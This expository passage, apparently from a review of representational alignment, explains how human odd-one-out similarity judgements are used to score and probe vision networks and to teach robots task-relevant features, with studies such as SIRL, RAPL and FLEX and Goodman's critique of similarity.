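People disagree about many triplets, so it is useful to have a model that predicts how often they will choose each item. The softmax rule does this by turning the three similarities into probabilities. If $S_{ij}$ is the similarity of items $i$ and $j$, the probability that $i$ and $j$ go together, leaving out $k$, is

$$p(\{i,j\}) = \frac{e^{S_{ij}}}{e^{S_{ij}} + e^{S_{ik}} + e^{S_{jk}}}.$$

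With the person's cosines, the red cube has a 67% probability of being the odd one out, the blue ball 20% and the red ball 13%. With the machine's cosines, the blue ball has a 67% probability and the red cube 20%.

Because cosines can't go above 1 or below −1, this rule never gives an item more than about 79%, even in triplets where nearly everybody agrees. Researchers can correct this by multiplying all similarities by a constant $\tau$. With $\tau = 5$, the person's 67% becomes 99.7%. The constant doesn't affect which item comes first, so it doesn't change the zero-shot score. Muttenthaler, Dippel and colleagues calibrated $\tau$ for each network, which means that when the network's top choice has a probability of, say, 70%, that choice should match people's about 70% of the time.

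### Comparing whole tables of similarities

Studies that use the multi-arrangement task have no triplets to score. They collect a distance for every pair of items, so it is natural to compare two complete tables. Representational similarity analysis (RSA) makes one table of pairwise similarities for people and one for the network, then correlates their entries. The two representations can have different numbers of dimensions because RSA compares only the tables. Muttenthaler, Sucholutsky and colleagues trace the idea of comparing relations between items, rather than the items themselves, to work by the psychologists Shepard and Chipman in 1970.

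The two columns of cosines above are such tables. Their Pearson correlation is −0.04, so by this measure there is almost no agreement between the person and the machine. Their Spearman correlation, which uses only the order of the entries, is 0.5, because both rank the red cube and the blue ball as the least similar pair. Three pairs are too few for a real study, but the example shows that RSA can give partial credit where the odd-one-out score gives none, and that the amount depends on the type of correlation.

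### Fitting a linear probe

A small change makes the machine's embedding match the person's. Halving every colour number and doubling every shape number turns (2, 1) into (1, 2), (2, −1) into (1, −2) and (−2, 1) into (−1, 2). The machine then leaves out the red cube, as the person does.

A linear probe looks for such a change automatically. It multiplies each embedding $\mathbf{x}$ by a matrix $W$. For the toys,

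$$W = \begin{pmatrix} 0.5 & 0 \\ 0 & 2 \end{pmatrix}.$$

The researcher never needs the person's numbers, because the computer finds $W$ from the person's choices. Muttenthaler, Dippel and colleagues set $S_{ij} = (W\mathbf{x}_i)\cdot(W\mathbf{x}_j)$, put these similarities into the softmax rule, and searched for the matrix that minimises

$$-\frac{1}{n}\sum_{s=1}^{n} \log p(\text{the pair that the person put together in triplet } s) \;+\; \lambda \lVert W\rVert_2^2.$$

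The first term is large when the model gives a low probability to what people chose. Before the change, the machine gives the person's answer 20%, so the term is $-\ln 0.20 = 1.6$. With the $W$ above, the similarities are 3, −3 and −5, the probability is 99.7% and the term is almost zero. If only 67% of people left out the red cube, a probability of 99.7% would make the term large whenever somebody chose another toy. Fitting would then shrink the whole matrix by a factor of $\sqrt5$, which brings the probabilities back to 67%, 20% and 13%. The second term discourages large entries in $W$, and the researcher sets its strength $\lambda$ by trying several values.

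The probe needs this restraint because it has so many adjustable numbers. VGG-16, a classifier that psychologists often use, has 4,096 numbers in its last layer before the output, so $W$ has about 16.8 million entries, while Muttenthaler, Dippel and colleagues fitted each probe to roughly 433,000 triplets. A matrix that large could learn peculiarities of individual photographs without finding a general rule about colour or shape.

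They therefore tested each probe on objects that were not in its training data. They assigned two thirds of the objects to training and one third to testing, and kept a triplet only if all three of its objects were in the same group. This left $(2/3)^3$, or about 30%, of the triplets for training and $(1/3)^3$, or about 4%, for testing, so they had to discard the remaining two thirds. Setting aside some triplets would not have been enough, because each THINGS object appears in about 2,400 of the 1.46 million triplets and the test objects would also have appeared in training.

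### Two meanings of "the same features"

Whether the person and the machine in the example use the same features depends on whether that includes giving them the same weights. A linear transformation can recover both colour and shape from the machine's embedding, but colour dominates the machine's similarities and shape dominates the person's. The zero-shot score depends on these weights as well as on what the embedding contains. The probe can change the weights, so its score mainly shows what a linear transformation can recover.

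A probe can't add a feature that the machine doesn't represent. A machine that represented only colour would give the red ball and the red cube the same embedding. No matrix can separate two identical embeddings, so this machine would always pair the red toys. A feature may also be present in a form that a linear transformation can't extract, which Muttenthaler, Dippel and colleagues name as a limitation of their work.

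Which meaning matters depends on what the embedding is for. An image search that returns the nearest pictures uses the weights as they are, so if they favour colour, a person who cares about shape may get a page of red objects. A robot designer who plans to learn the owner's weights later can start from an embedding from which the features can be recovered. The formal definition of alignment by Bobu and colleagues follows this second approach, since it allows any linear transformation before measuring the difference. *Model-Behavior Alignment under Flexible Evaluation* examines whether this freedom has the drawback of making different models hard to tell apart.

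Real networks do weight features differently from people. *Dimensions underlying the representational alignment of deep neural networks with humans* used VGG-16's unchanged embeddings to generate choices for 20 million triplets, then derived the dimensions behind those choices by the same method as for people. This gave 70 dimensions for the network and 68 for people, with an RSA correlation of 0.55 between the two. Raters who did not know each dimension's source judged most of the human ones to be about what kind of thing an object is or what it is for. More of the network's dimensions were about appearance, such as roundness or greenness, or mixed appearance with meaning. Four other networks showed the same bias, though it was weaker in CLIP, which was trained to match images with their captions.

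### The 2022 comparison of vision models

Muttenthaler, Dippel and colleagues tested whether networks that classify images better also group them more like people do. They scored nearly 80 existing networks on the first release of THINGS answers, where guessing gives 33.3% and the ceiling is about 67%. The standard measure of classification is ImageNet accuracy, the share of test photographs that a network places in the correct category out of 1,000.

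The correlation between ImageNet accuracy and the zero-shot score was only 0.099, so accuracy accounts for about 1% of the variation in the score.

| Network and training | ImageNet accuracy | Zero-shot score | Score with probe |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlexNet, ImageNet labels | 56.5% | 50.5% | 53.8% |
| VGG-16, ImageNet labels | 71.6% | 52.1% | 55.9% |
| ViT-L/16, ImageNet labels | 75.1% | 37.0% | 51.4% |
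| SimCLR, ImageNet without labels | 69.7% | 47.3% | 56.4% |
| CLIP ViT-L/14, images with captions | 83.9% | 46.7% | 60.6% |
| ViT-G/14, three billion labelled images | 89.0% | 53.9% | 61.2% |

To check whether the triplet format was obscuring a link between ImageNet accuracy and agreement with people, the researchers built 50,000 triplets from a labelled dataset. Each had two images from one broad class, such as vehicles, and one from another. Models' accuracy at picking the odd one out in these triplets had a correlation of 0.70 with their ImageNet accuracy. Good classifiers can thus pick the odd one out when the labels settle the answer, but this skill is a poor predictor of how well they match people's answers.

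AlexNet and CLIP illustrate the two meanings of "the same features". AlexNet, a much older and weaker network, agrees with people more often than CLIP does when the embeddings are unchanged, but CLIP is almost seven points ahead when a probe is used. Much of what people respond to is evidently in CLIP's embedding but with the wrong weights, as in the example of the machine with the toys. Reweighting adds only about three points to AlexNet's score, so its embedding probably lacks some of these features or holds them in a form that a linear transformation can't recover.

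Comparing networks that differ in many ways can't show which difference affects the score, so Muttenthaler, Dippel and colleagues also examined groups in which only one thing varied. Architecture, the way a network's layers are built and connected, hardly mattered. Sixteen networks with different architectures but the same training objective ranged from 72% to 81% in ImageNet accuracy, yet with a probe they all scored between 55.0% and 56.1% on the human answers. Having more parameters didn't help either.

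The objective, the quantity that training tries to improve, mattered more. The researchers compared versions of one architecture, ResNet-50, that were trained on the same images and reached nearly the same ImageNet accuracy. The version with a standard objective scored 50.9% zero-shot. A version whose objective favours slightly less than full certainty in the correct label scored 45.8%, and one whose objective compares images with categories by cosine similarity scored 52.8%.

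Differences were also large among ResNet-50 networks that had learned without labels. SimCLR and MoCo-v2, which use contrastive learning to push different images apart, scored 47% to 48%. SwAV and Barlow Twins, which Muttenthaler, Dippel and colleagues class as non-contrastive, scored about 42%, even though they did better on ImageNet. It seems plausible that training a network to tell images apart helps it judge which images belong together, but there were only a few networks of each type.

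The training data made the clearest difference once a probe had adjusted the weights. Networks trained on images with captions, and the one trained on three billion labelled images, all reached about 60% to 61%, while those trained on ImageNet's 1,000 categories stayed below 57%. Variety seems to matter more than quantity, because scores hardly differed among captioned datasets ranging from 400 million to 6.6 billion images. The researchers therefore doubted that larger datasets would close the gap to the 64% reached by an embedding fitted directly to people's answers.

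The researchers found the same patterns when they ran RSA on two older studies, in each of which 20 people had arranged images on a screen instead of answering odd-one-out questions. ImageNet accuracy did not predict agreement with people, and the training objective and data mattered more than architecture. The matrices fitted to THINGS triplets also improved agreement with these arrangements without refitting. This is good evidence that a probe learns something general about how people weight features, because both the images and the question were different.

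### Which concepts the models captured

An overall score can hide that a network handles some features well and others badly. To score features separately, Muttenthaler, Dippel and colleagues used an embedding from *VICE*, in which Muttenthaler, Zheng and colleagues had fitted 45 readable dimensions to the human answers. They kept only the triplets that this embedding predicted correctly, so a perfect network could reach 100%. They then sorted the triplets by the strongest dimension in the two items people had paired. If people had paired an apple with a loaf of bread, for example, the triplet would probably count towards food.

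Networks captured food and animals well but had much more trouble with sports equipment and objects that people associate with royalty. The networks trained only on ImageNet did worst on these two groups. A tennis racket and a football don't look much alike, so a network probably needs to have learned what they are for to group them, and captions may help with that. The dimensions that best explained people's answers were also the easiest to recover from the networks.

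The ranking of networks on the vehicle dimension also depends heavily on the weights. With unchanged embeddings, the networks trained on captions were among the worst on this dimension, and some ResNets trained on ImageNet were the best. With a probe, the caption networks and the network trained on three billion images led on almost every concept, with a few exceptions such as outdoor objects and powdery things.

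On triplets with an obvious answer, where people were most certain, the caption networks made almost no errors, even without a probe, while the ImageNet networks still disagreed with people 10% to 30% of the time. Much of the caption networks' remaining disagreement is therefore on triplets where people are less sure.

Muttenthaler, Greff and colleagues (2024), in *Aligning Machine and Human Visual Representations across Abstraction Levels*, tested newer networks on odd-one-out questions of different breadth before retraining them on human-like judgements. When the question was about the boundary of a category, classifiers and caption networks matched the majority human answer 82% to 94% of the time. When the three images came from broadly different categories, they matched it 36% to 57% of the time, and the lowest of these scores is close to guessing. One classifier placed lizards near some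 plants and fruits because of similar texture, colour or background. ImageNet labels teach a network to tell a lizard from a snake, but they don't indicate that both are animals and a fern is not.

### What newer models have changed

Better classifiers are still not reliably more human-like. Athreya and Malladi (2026), in *More Accurate, Less Human*, applied the same cosine rule to 15 image networks on 500 THINGS triplets. An early version of CLIP scored highest, at 49.8%. The more recent SigLIP 2 and DINOv2 scored about 43%, and the lowest score was 30%. Commercial chat models, which answered in text, scored between 31% and 56%, and the small GPT-5-Nano beat the later GPT-5.4 by 15 points.

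These percentages can't be compared with those from 2022. Athreya and Malladi score the models against the most common human choice, and they use a ceiling of 86.3%, based on how consistent one person's answers are, rather than the 67% ceiling based on agreement between people. A ResNet-50 scored eight points lower here than a standard ResNet-50 did in 2022, perhaps because the layer or training recipe was different. With 500 triplets, each score is uncertain by about four points either way.

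Within the study, the four networks trained on captions averaged 46%, against 40% for those trained without labels and 38% for ordinary classifiers. Athreya and Malladi attribute the difference to the training objective. But caption networks usually also learn from larger and more varied sets of images, so these averages don't show whether the objective or the data was responsible. The ranking also changed with the feature being tested. When the three items were patches of colour, DINOv2 agreed with people 70% of the time and CLIP only 51%.

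Chang Ortega, Le Lan and colleagues (2026) tested the objective more cleanly in *Not Too Generative, Not Too Discriminative*, by changing it gradually while keeping the architecture and data fixed. At one extreme a network learned only to assign labels, and at the other only what images are likely to look like. On all six comparisons with people, including judgements of which distorted image patch is closer to an original, a mixture of the two matched best. None of the six used odd-one-out questions about objects, so the study supports the idea that the objective matters in general but doesn't show which mixture would do best on THINGS.

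Another approach is to look for dimensions that different networks share. In *Characterizing universal object representations across vision models* (2026), Mahner, Lam and colleagues broke the image similarities from each of 162 networks into 50 dimensions and measured how consistently each dimension recurred in the other networks. Networks with more shared dimensions predicted human odd-one-out choices better (correlation 0.76). The more widely shared half of a network's dimensions matched people's choices on 42% of triplets, and the other half on 37%. When people looked at the images belonging to each dimension, they usually found a recognisable concept in the shared dimensions and no clear pattern in the rest.

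Yet the rare dimensions contributed as much to a network's similarities as the shared ones did. This may help explain why unchanged embeddings do poorly. The zero-shot score gives the rare dimensions full weight, whereas a probe can reduce it.

Neither a network's ImageNet accuracy nor its size predicted how many shared dimensions it had. Architecture and the amount of training data had no clear effect either, and the training objective had a clear effect only in a group of networks trained on narrow visual tasks. Mahner and colleagues were testing what makes a dimension common among networks, so their result is compatible with the earlier finding that data affects agreement with people. Some of their controlled comparisons were small, and the one on the amount of data had only twelve networks.

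All of these scores assume that people's weights stay the same from one question to the next. Born, Neuhäuser and colleagues (2026), in *Context Sensitivity Improves Human-Machine Visual Alignment*, let the weights depend on a fourth image. In their example, the first three images were a dog, a canoe and a horse-drawn cart. A model with fixed weights grouped the two vehicles and left out the dog. When the fourth image was a deer, people grouped the dog with the horse and left out the canoe, and so did the model with adjustable weights. The equivalent in the toy example would be a person who normally sorts by shape but switches to colour when the surroundings make colour stand out.

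On held-out questions, DINOv2 scored 54% without changes, 59% with one fitted transformation and 66% when the weights could vary. For SigLIP, the scores were 47%, 58% and 68%. The increases are large, but the test was easier than the one in 2022 because Born and colleagues divided the data by question rather than by image, so a photograph in a test question could also appear in training.

The last increase has another possible explanation. The answers came from the grids of Roads and Love, where people picked the two images most like a central one. Born and colleagues treated those two as the closest pair and an image that people did not pick as the odd one out. A model given the central image can answer many of these questions correctly by choosing the image least like it, without reweighting any features. Asking people directly for the odd one out, with a fourth image in view, would help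 distinguish the two explanations.

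## Comparing robot motions to learn which features matter

Researchers can also use similarity judgements to build a representation from scratch. In *SIRL* (Similarity-based Implicit Representation Learning), Bobu and colleagues trained a network on people's comparisons of robot movements so that the robot would learn which features matter before it learned what any particular person wants.

### From three movements to an embedding

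A trajectory is a movement recorded as a series of positions over time. In a trajectory similarity query, a person watches three trajectories and picks the two that are most alike, which is the odd-one-out task applied to movements. A neural network $\phi$ turns each trajectory $\xi$ into an embedding, and the distance between two trajectories is

$$d(\xi_1,\xi_2) = \lVert \phi(\xi_1) - \phi(\xi_2) \rVert_2^2.$$

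Training should bring the two trajectories that the person paired closer to each other than to the third. The triplet loss measures how far the network still is from this goal. For an anchor $\xi_A$, its partner $\xi_P$ and the odd one out $\xi_N$, it is

$$\mathcal{L}(\xi_A,\xi_P,\xi_N) = \max\big(d(\xi_A,\xi_P) - d(\xi_A,\xi_N) + \alpha,\; 0\big).$$

The loss is zero when the anchor is closer to its partner than to the odd one out by at least the margin $\alpha$. Without a margin, the network could reach zero loss by giving every trajectory the same embedding.

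A trajectory query has no reference item to serve as the anchor, so Bobu and colleagues calculate the loss twice, with each of the paired trajectories as the anchor in turn, and add the results. Suppose each embedding is a single number, the margin is 1, and a person paired the trajectories at 0 and 2, leaving out the one at 3. With the trajectory at 0 as the anchor, the loss is max(4 − 9 + 1, 0) = 0. With the trajectory at 2 as the anchor, it is max(4 − 1 + 1, 0) = 4, because this trajectory is closer to the odd one out than to its partner. Moving its embedding from 2 to 1 brings both losses to zero.

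Only then does the robot learn what somebody wants. The person watches two trajectories at a time and chooses the better one. A second network, $R$, learns to give each embedding a reward that explains these choices, according to the rule

$$P(\xi_A \text{ preferred to } \xi_B) = \frac{e^{R(\phi(\xi_A))}}{e^{R(\phi(\xi_A))} + e^{R(\phi(\xi_B))}}.$$

A trajectory with a reward one point higher should win 73% of comparisons, and one two points higher should win 88%, so the rule allows for occasional mistakes. The embedding stays fixed during this stage, so only $R$ has to change if the owner of the coffee robot wants the mug high today and low tomorrow.

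### Two measures of success

Feature prediction error measures whether the embedding contains the features that matter. The researchers fit a linear probe to predict each feature's true value, then calculate its mean squared error on trajectories they did not use for fitting. Test preference accuracy measures whether the embedding helps the robot learn what people want. It is the share of a person's held-out preferences that the learned reward predicts correctly, and random guessing would score 50%.

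The first measure requires researchers to know which features matter and what values those features have. They know this in simulations because they program the simulated person.

### The simulations

Bobu and colleagues built two simulated environments. In GridRobot, a robot crosses a five-by-five grid containing a laptop and two obstacles. The four true features are the robot's distance from each of these three objects and its final angle. JacoRobot simulates an arm with seven joints at a table, next to a laptop and a person. Its four features are height above the table, how upright the gripper is, horizontal distance from the laptop, and distance from the person. Passing in front of the person counts as closer than passing to the side. The network never receives these features. In JacoRobot, it receives 2,037 numbers per trajectory, mostly the positions and rotations of joints and objects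 at 21 moments.

The simulated person answered each similarity query by pairing the two trajectories whose four feature values were closest. This assumes premise 1 of the inference, that similarity answers reflect the features that matter. The simulations can therefore show whether a network can recover features from such answers, but not whether people answer that way.

The researchers compared SIRL with four other ways of getting an embedding.

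| Name | How the network got its embedding |
|---|---|
| VAE | by compressing trajectories and reconstructing them, without human answers |
| SinglePref | from the preferences of one simulated person who weights all features equally |
| MultiPref | from the preferences of 10 or 50 simulated people with different weights |
| Random | from random starting values, without any training |

SIRL, SinglePref and MultiPref each received the same number of answers, between 100 and 1,000. With enough answers, SIRL had the lowest feature prediction error in both environments. With 1,000 answers, it also had the highest test preference accuracy, averaged over 20 new reward functions that combined the four features with different weights. With only 100 answers in JacoRobot, SIRL on its own predicted preferences no better than chance.

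The random embedding often did better than those trained on preferences. The researchers let the reward network adjust every embedding except SIRL's, because this gave each method its best result, so "random" here amounts to learning each person's reward from scratch. Bobu and colleagues suggest that preference training can pick up properties that only correlate with the answers, and that learning is harder from a wrong starting point than from none. SinglePref has the further problem that when a person weights four features equally, a network can predict their preferences from the weighted sum alone, which doesn't reveal the four separate values. Training on many people should help, but 1,000 answers divided among 50 people leave only 20 for each.

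Choosing among three pairs can convey about 1.6 times as much information as choosing between two trajectories, and it requires watching three movements instead of two. This may explain some of SIRL's advantage when both methods get the same number of answers, but it doesn't explain why preference training was often worse than no training.

The tests also did not include cases where a spurious correlation stops holding, which is when relying on it is dangerous. Training and test trajectories came from the same random procedure, so neither measure shows what would happen at a lower table, where the elbow angle no longer indicates the mug's height. An embedding could contain the elbow angle alongside all four features and still get a perfect score on feature prediction error.

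### The study with ten people

For the user study, Bobu and colleagues removed the simulated person from JacoRobot and kept two features, height above the table and distance from the laptop. They recruited ten people aged 20 to 28 on campus, most with a technical background. Participants watched the movements on a screen, where they could replay them, rotate the view and see each movement's path as a line.

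The researchers first explained the two features and gave examples of what someone might want. After some practice, each participant answered 100 similarity queries, and the researchers trained one shared embedding on all 1,000 answers. They then assigned each participant a scenario, such as smoke in the kitchen that requires the robot to stay high above the table, and collected 100 preferences that fitted it. For each person, they trained a reward on 70 of these preferences and tested it on the other 30, repeating this with 50 different splits.

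The shared embedding had about half the feature prediction error of a random one (p < 0.0001). It also predicted preferences better in three tests. One used the participants' real preferences. Another left each person's similarity answers out of the embedding before predicting that person's preferences. The third used simulated preferences, which contain less noise.

| Preferences to predict | F(1, 18) | p | Variation due to method |
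|---|---|---|---|
| Participants' own | 6.02 | 0.025 | 25% |
| Participants left out of the embedding | 4.75 | 0.043 | 21% |
| Simulated | 16.11 | < 0.001 | 47% |

F compares the difference between the two methods with the spread of scores within each, and p is the probability of a difference at least this large if the methods were equally good. The last column, calculated from F, is the share of variation in the scores that the choice of method accounts for. Bobu and colleagues acknowledge that the effect was much smaller than in the simulations. Their tests treat the 20 scores as unrelated, although both methods predicted the same ten people's preferences. A paired test would have suited the design better and could have made the evidence look stronger or weaker.

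The result for participants left out of the embedding matters most in practice, because it suggests that a manufacturer could collect similarity answers from a crowd and use them for a new owner. But all ten participants had heard the same explanation of the same two features, which partly explains why they shared a representation. Ten owners with their own kitchens might agree less. The study also compared the embedding learned from real people's similarity answers only with a random one. It showed that the learned embedding was better, but didn't test whether similarity answers are more useful than the same number of preferences.

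### What participants were told and what they could see

Bobu and colleagues concede that by explaining the features they "almost 'engineered'" the participants' representation. They reply that similarity queries are meant for people who already live with a robot and know what they want from it. Few such people existed, so the researchers had to describe the contexts themselves. They propose a less structured study once robots are more common. For now, halving the feature prediction error shows that people can convey two features they have just learned about, but the robot's designers want to learn about features that nobody has mentioned.

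Some participants also struggled to weigh the two features against each other. If one movement matches a second in height and a third in distance from the laptop, which one it resembles more depends on which feature counts for more. Bobu and colleagues attribute the difficulty partly to their instructions, but they also think it is a more general problem when several features change at once. They suggest building the representation in rounds, so that later queries can focus on one feature at a time. They still expect similarity queries to reveal more than preferences for a single task.

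The third weakness was that the movements were shown on a flat screen. Some participants judged the same movements differently from different viewpoints, and the researchers call for better interfaces. They also noticed that some queries took people much longer than others, and suggest giving less weight to slow answers.

Better displays are possible, but they can bring back the first weakness. In *FARPLS*, Lyu, Bai and colleagues (2024) interviewed 12 people who had compared 36 pairs of videos of a robot arm moving cans. The participants chose which movement they preferred rather than judging which were alike, but the difficulties of watching were similar. One person missed a small collision between a can and the table. Another first thought that a robot must never knock a can over, but changed that priority after seeing that it could still pick up a fallen can. All 12 gave safety or efficiency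 as their main criterion, while some ignored specialists' measures because they found them unimportant or hard to interpret.

Lyu and colleagues then built an interface that marks key moments, such as collisions, and highlights features with unusual values. In a test with 42 people, its users gave more consistent answers and noticed more details than users of an ordinary interface, though they took longer. In a similarity study, however, highlighting collisions would suggest to people that collisions matter. The researcher would get more consistent answers about features on a prepared list but learn less about features missing from it.

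### Recovery error and the person's side of the definition

In Bobu and colleagues' formal definition of alignment, the first term is the recovery error that remains after the best linear transformation, and the second is the penalty $\lambda$ on the embedding's size. Feature prediction error is nearly the same as the first term.

The error is a sum over all situations, including rare ones, because a representation should capture everything that matters for the task. Bobu and colleagues also require that people can understand the representation, but they don't add a separate term for this. They expect it to follow largely from easy recovery, because a robot that can translate its representation into the person's can show examples labelled in the person's terms. They use squared distance for convenience and note that other measures could replace it.

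The penalty is rough because it depends only on how many numbers an embedding has. All the trained embeddings in *SIRL* had the same size, so they received the same penalty, even if one used a spare number for the elbow angle and another left it empty. The penalty matters mainly in comparisons with raw input. In an appendix, Bobu and colleagues recalculated the *SIRL* results for the robot arm with $\lambda$ = 0.0001, which gives a penalty of about 0.2 for the 2,037 numbers of raw input and 0.0006 for an embedding of six numbers. An embedding trained on enough similarity answers was better aligned than the raw input or the VAE, but one trained on too few scored poorly.

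They could make this calculation only because the person was simulated. For a real owner, they would need the value of every feature in the owner's mind for every situation. If the owner could supply those values, similarity queries would be unnecessary. Bobu and colleagues acknowledge that they have no practical way to solve the full problem and present the definition as a standard for judging approximations.

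Similarity answers provide part of what is missing. They show which distances in the person's representation are larger than others, but not the feature values behind those distances. If height and laptop distance form the two axes of a map, turning or enlarging the whole map changes no answer, so similarity data cannot show which direction is "height". The definition allows for this, because a linear transformation can undo both changes. But a researcher who has only the answers has no true feature values to compare the result with, and must judge the embedding by how well it predicts further answers or preferences. In the user study, the researchers avoided this problem by choosing the two "true" features themselves.

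To extend the definition to several users, Bobu and colleagues suggest aligning the robot with the union of everyone's features, with each person separately, or with the union first and then each person. The last option resembles learning features from a crowd and their weights from the robot's owner.

### Triplets from preferences

Similarity queries take time that users might rather spend telling the robot what they want. Tian, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *Maximizing Alignment with Minimal Feedback*, get triplets from preferences instead. In their method, RAPL (Representation-Aligned Preference-based Learning), a person ranks three videos from best to worst. The method treats the best video as more similar to the second than to the worst, then adjusts a pretrained image network so that the distances between its representations of the videos agree with these triplets.

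To calculate the distance between two videos, RAPL matches the frames of one with the frames of the other so that the total difference between the matched frames' embeddings is as small as possible. That total is the distance. RAPL also calculates the reward from this distance, so a robot scores well when its frames closely match those of a demonstration the person likes. RAPL therefore needs no separate reward network, and all the human feedback can go into learning the representation.

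A triplet derived from preferences can contradict a similarity judgement. Suppose an owner wants the mug high and far from the laptop, and gives both features equal weight.

| Movement | Height | Laptop distance | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 3 | 3 | 6 |
| B | 5 | 0 | 5 |
| C | 2 | 2 | 4 |

The owner ranks A first, B second and C last, so RAPL would place A closer to B than to C. But A and C differ by only one unit in each feature, while B passes directly over the laptop. The owner would probably pair A with C if asked which movements are alike. Tian and colleagues accept this mismatch because they want similarity to reflect preference. Their approach suits a robot that learns one task for one person. If the person's weights change, though, the rankings change too, and the representation may no longer fit.

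RAPL needed few rankings in simulation. With 150 rankings from a simulated person, a robot arm pushed objects together to a goal in about 70% of attempts, as often as when it was trained with the true reward. With 25 rankings, it still succeeded in about 45%. A standard method that learns a reward directly from the same 150 rankings stayed near 10%, and 300 rankings improved it only slightly. RAPL also had ten expert demonstrations to match, which the direct method did not use. But methods that used other image representations with the same demonstrations and matching procedure also stayed near 10%, so the difference must come mostly from the representation.

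Tian and colleagues also found that, after training with RAPL, the objects and the goal area were the parts of the image that contributed most to the embedding, whereas the direct method relied heavily on the robot's arm and the background. This may explain why a reward learned from videos of one arm also worked on a different model of arm. Such transfer across embodiments is a demanding test of whether a representation has captured the task rather than features of a particular robot. Brown (2024) found in *Representation Alignment from Human Feedback for Cross-Embodiment Reward Learning from Mixed-Quality Demonstrations* that earlier methods struggle with this transfer when some demonstrations are poor, and that different ways of using human feedback lead to qualitatively different rewards.

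Tian and colleagues collected 20 rankings for each of three tasks on a real robot. The person wanted the robot to lift a cup by its handle, hold a bag of chips by the edge, and place a fork gently in a bowl without touching the tines. They trained RAPL on these rankings, used its reward to generate 200 artificial rankings, and retrained the robot's controller on the artificial ones. Each score is the share of 15 attempts in which the robot did what the person wanted.

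| Source of the rankings used for retraining | Cup | Fork | Chips |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (original controller) | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.4 |
| RAPL, from 20 human rankings | 0.8 | 0.5 | 0.7 |
| Direct reward, from 20 human rankings | 0.3 | 0.1 | 0.4 |
| Direct reward, from 60 human rankings | 0.7 | 0.4 | 0.4 |
| 100 human rankings, used as they are | 0.7 | 0.7 | 0.6 |

A difference of 0.1 is only one or two attempts, so RAPL and the 100 human rankings are roughly equal on the cup and the chips. RAPL's gain over the direct method with 20 rankings is much larger, which matters because collecting 200 rankings for one task took about a day.

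In *Contrastive Learning from Exploratory Actions*, Dennler, Nikolaidis and Matarić (2025) use an approach that requires no questions, because they consider similarity queries tedious and largely unrelated to the user's own goal. The *SIRL* study had also told participants what to prefer, which they wanted to avoid. They let 25 people design signals for a small household robot that helps find lost items, choosing from thousands of video clips, sounds and head movements. Whenever someone browsed a list, the researchers recorded which options that person tried on the robot and which they ignored. The researchers then formed triplets of two options from one of these groups and one from the other, and applied the same two-way loss as *SIRL*.

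In a second study with 42 other people, the resulting features were better for learning preferences than self-supervised features. Participants chose their own preferences, which makes this a more natural test than assigned scenarios. However, the triplets assume that two ignored options are alike, even if a person passed over one sound for being too loud and another for being too sad. Large amounts of browsing data may average out such errors, but a similarity query avoids them by asking people which options are alike.

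### Correcting features in words

Later robot work often lets people name the feature. In *Trajectory Improvement and Reward Learning from Comparative Language Feedback*, Yang, Jun and colleagues (2024) trained a network to place movements and phrases in a shared space. If movement B stays farther from the stove than movement A, the step from A to B in that space should point in the same direction as the embedding of "move farther from the stove". When a user later says this about a new movement, the robot adds that step to the movement's position and infers that the user would prefer the result. It also infers that distance from the stove matters more at that moment than other features the user could have mentioned, such as speed.

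Ten people taught a real robot arm to fetch a spoon without passing over a pan, once by giving it such phrases and once by choosing between two movements. On average, they rated the language method 23.9% higher and spent 11.3% less time on each answer, although eight found choosing convenient and six found the language method convenient. The training phrases came from a short list of features that the researchers had written, including speed and distance from the pan. Yang and colleagues note that the model can't handle feedback about objects missing from its training data, so it doesn't solve the problem of the forgotten feature.

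In *CIVIL* (2025), people use language and markers to point out relevant objects while they demonstrate a task to a robot. The robot learns a representation that filters the other details out of its camera images. It can then perform new variations of the task without markers or instructions.

*Flexible Language-Guided Representation Editing for Adaptive Robot Behavior* (2026) describes FLEX, a system that changes the robot's list of features after every correction. When a user says "Don't spill coffee on my laptop!", a language model adds distance from the laptop to the list, broadens it to cover all electronic devices, and removes an irrelevant bowl. The language model also writes the code that computes each feature. Demonstrations then determine the weights. FLEX keeps features and weights separate, as *SIRL* does, but people can read its features.

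The researchers tested FLEX in seven simulated situations that called for different combinations of these edits, scoring behaviour from 0 (worst possible) to 1 (best). FLEX scored between 0.91 and 1.00. A method that could only add features scored as low as 0.59, and one that could only remove them from a long list scored as low as 0.43. Twelve people then typed corrections for a simulated arm and rated FLEX better than both alternatives at understanding what they meant. As in *SIRL*, the researchers had decided in advance what the participants should want, and showed them the ideal movement next to the robot's.

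Giving a correction is easier in one respect than listing features, because someone who has just watched the robot carry coffee over a laptop only needs to name what went wrong. But the robot has to make the mistake first, at least in simulation. FLEX also depends on the language model's common sense, which works for widely shared preferences but fails for personal or unusual ones, and it ignores what a correction such as "stay even further away" implies about weights. Some features of motion are also hard to put into words. An owner who dislikes the way an arm jerks as it slows down may find it easier to pick out two movements that share the fault than to describe it. Neither the language study with the spoon nor the tests of FLEX included similarity queries, so they don't show which method would find such a feature sooner.

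## Do people judge similarity by the features that matter to them?

The *SIRL* experiments could not test the first premise, because the researchers had decided in advance which features mattered. Philosophers and psychologists debated that premise long before roboticists used it, and several of their examples are hard to reconcile with it.

### Goodman's objection

The philosopher Nelson Goodman argued in a 1972 essay, which appeared in French as *Sept restrictions regardant la ressemblance* (2020), that we learn very little from "A is similar to B" until somebody adds in what respect. He also argued that counting shared properties can't show which things are more alike, because every pair shares the same number. Suppose the universe contains only a mug, a laptop and a cat, and that belonging to any collection of these things counts as a property. The mug and the laptop share two properties,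 since both belong to the collection of those two and to the collection of all three. The other two pairs also share two properties each. In a universe of $n$ things, any two share exactly $2^{n-2}$ properties.

A useful judgement of similarity gives some properties more importance than others, and their importance depends on who is comparing and why. In Goodman's example of suitcases at an airport, a passer-by may notice their shape and colour, while the pilot cares about their weight and the owner about where they are going. Another of his examples bears directly on the first premise. One glass holds water, a second holds hydrochloric acid, and a third holds water coloured red with vegetable dye. The first two look more alike because both liquids are colourless, but a thirsty person who knows what the glasses contain would group the first and third. The same person could sincerely give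 either answer, but only grouping the two glasses of water reflects what matters to somebody who wants a drink.

Saying how two things are similar makes the statement clear, but Goodman thought it also made the word "similar" unnecessary. "These movements are similar in that both keep the mug 30 centimetres above the table" means only that both keep it at that height. He was also sceptical of the maps of similarity that psychologists draw from laboratory comparisons. Nobody can say which conditions are the ordinary ones to check such a map against, so he thought the experiments create a measure of similarity instead of reflecting one that people already had. On this view, an embedding fitted to the THINGS answers describes how people sort three photographs on a screen, but may not describe how they sort things anywhere else.

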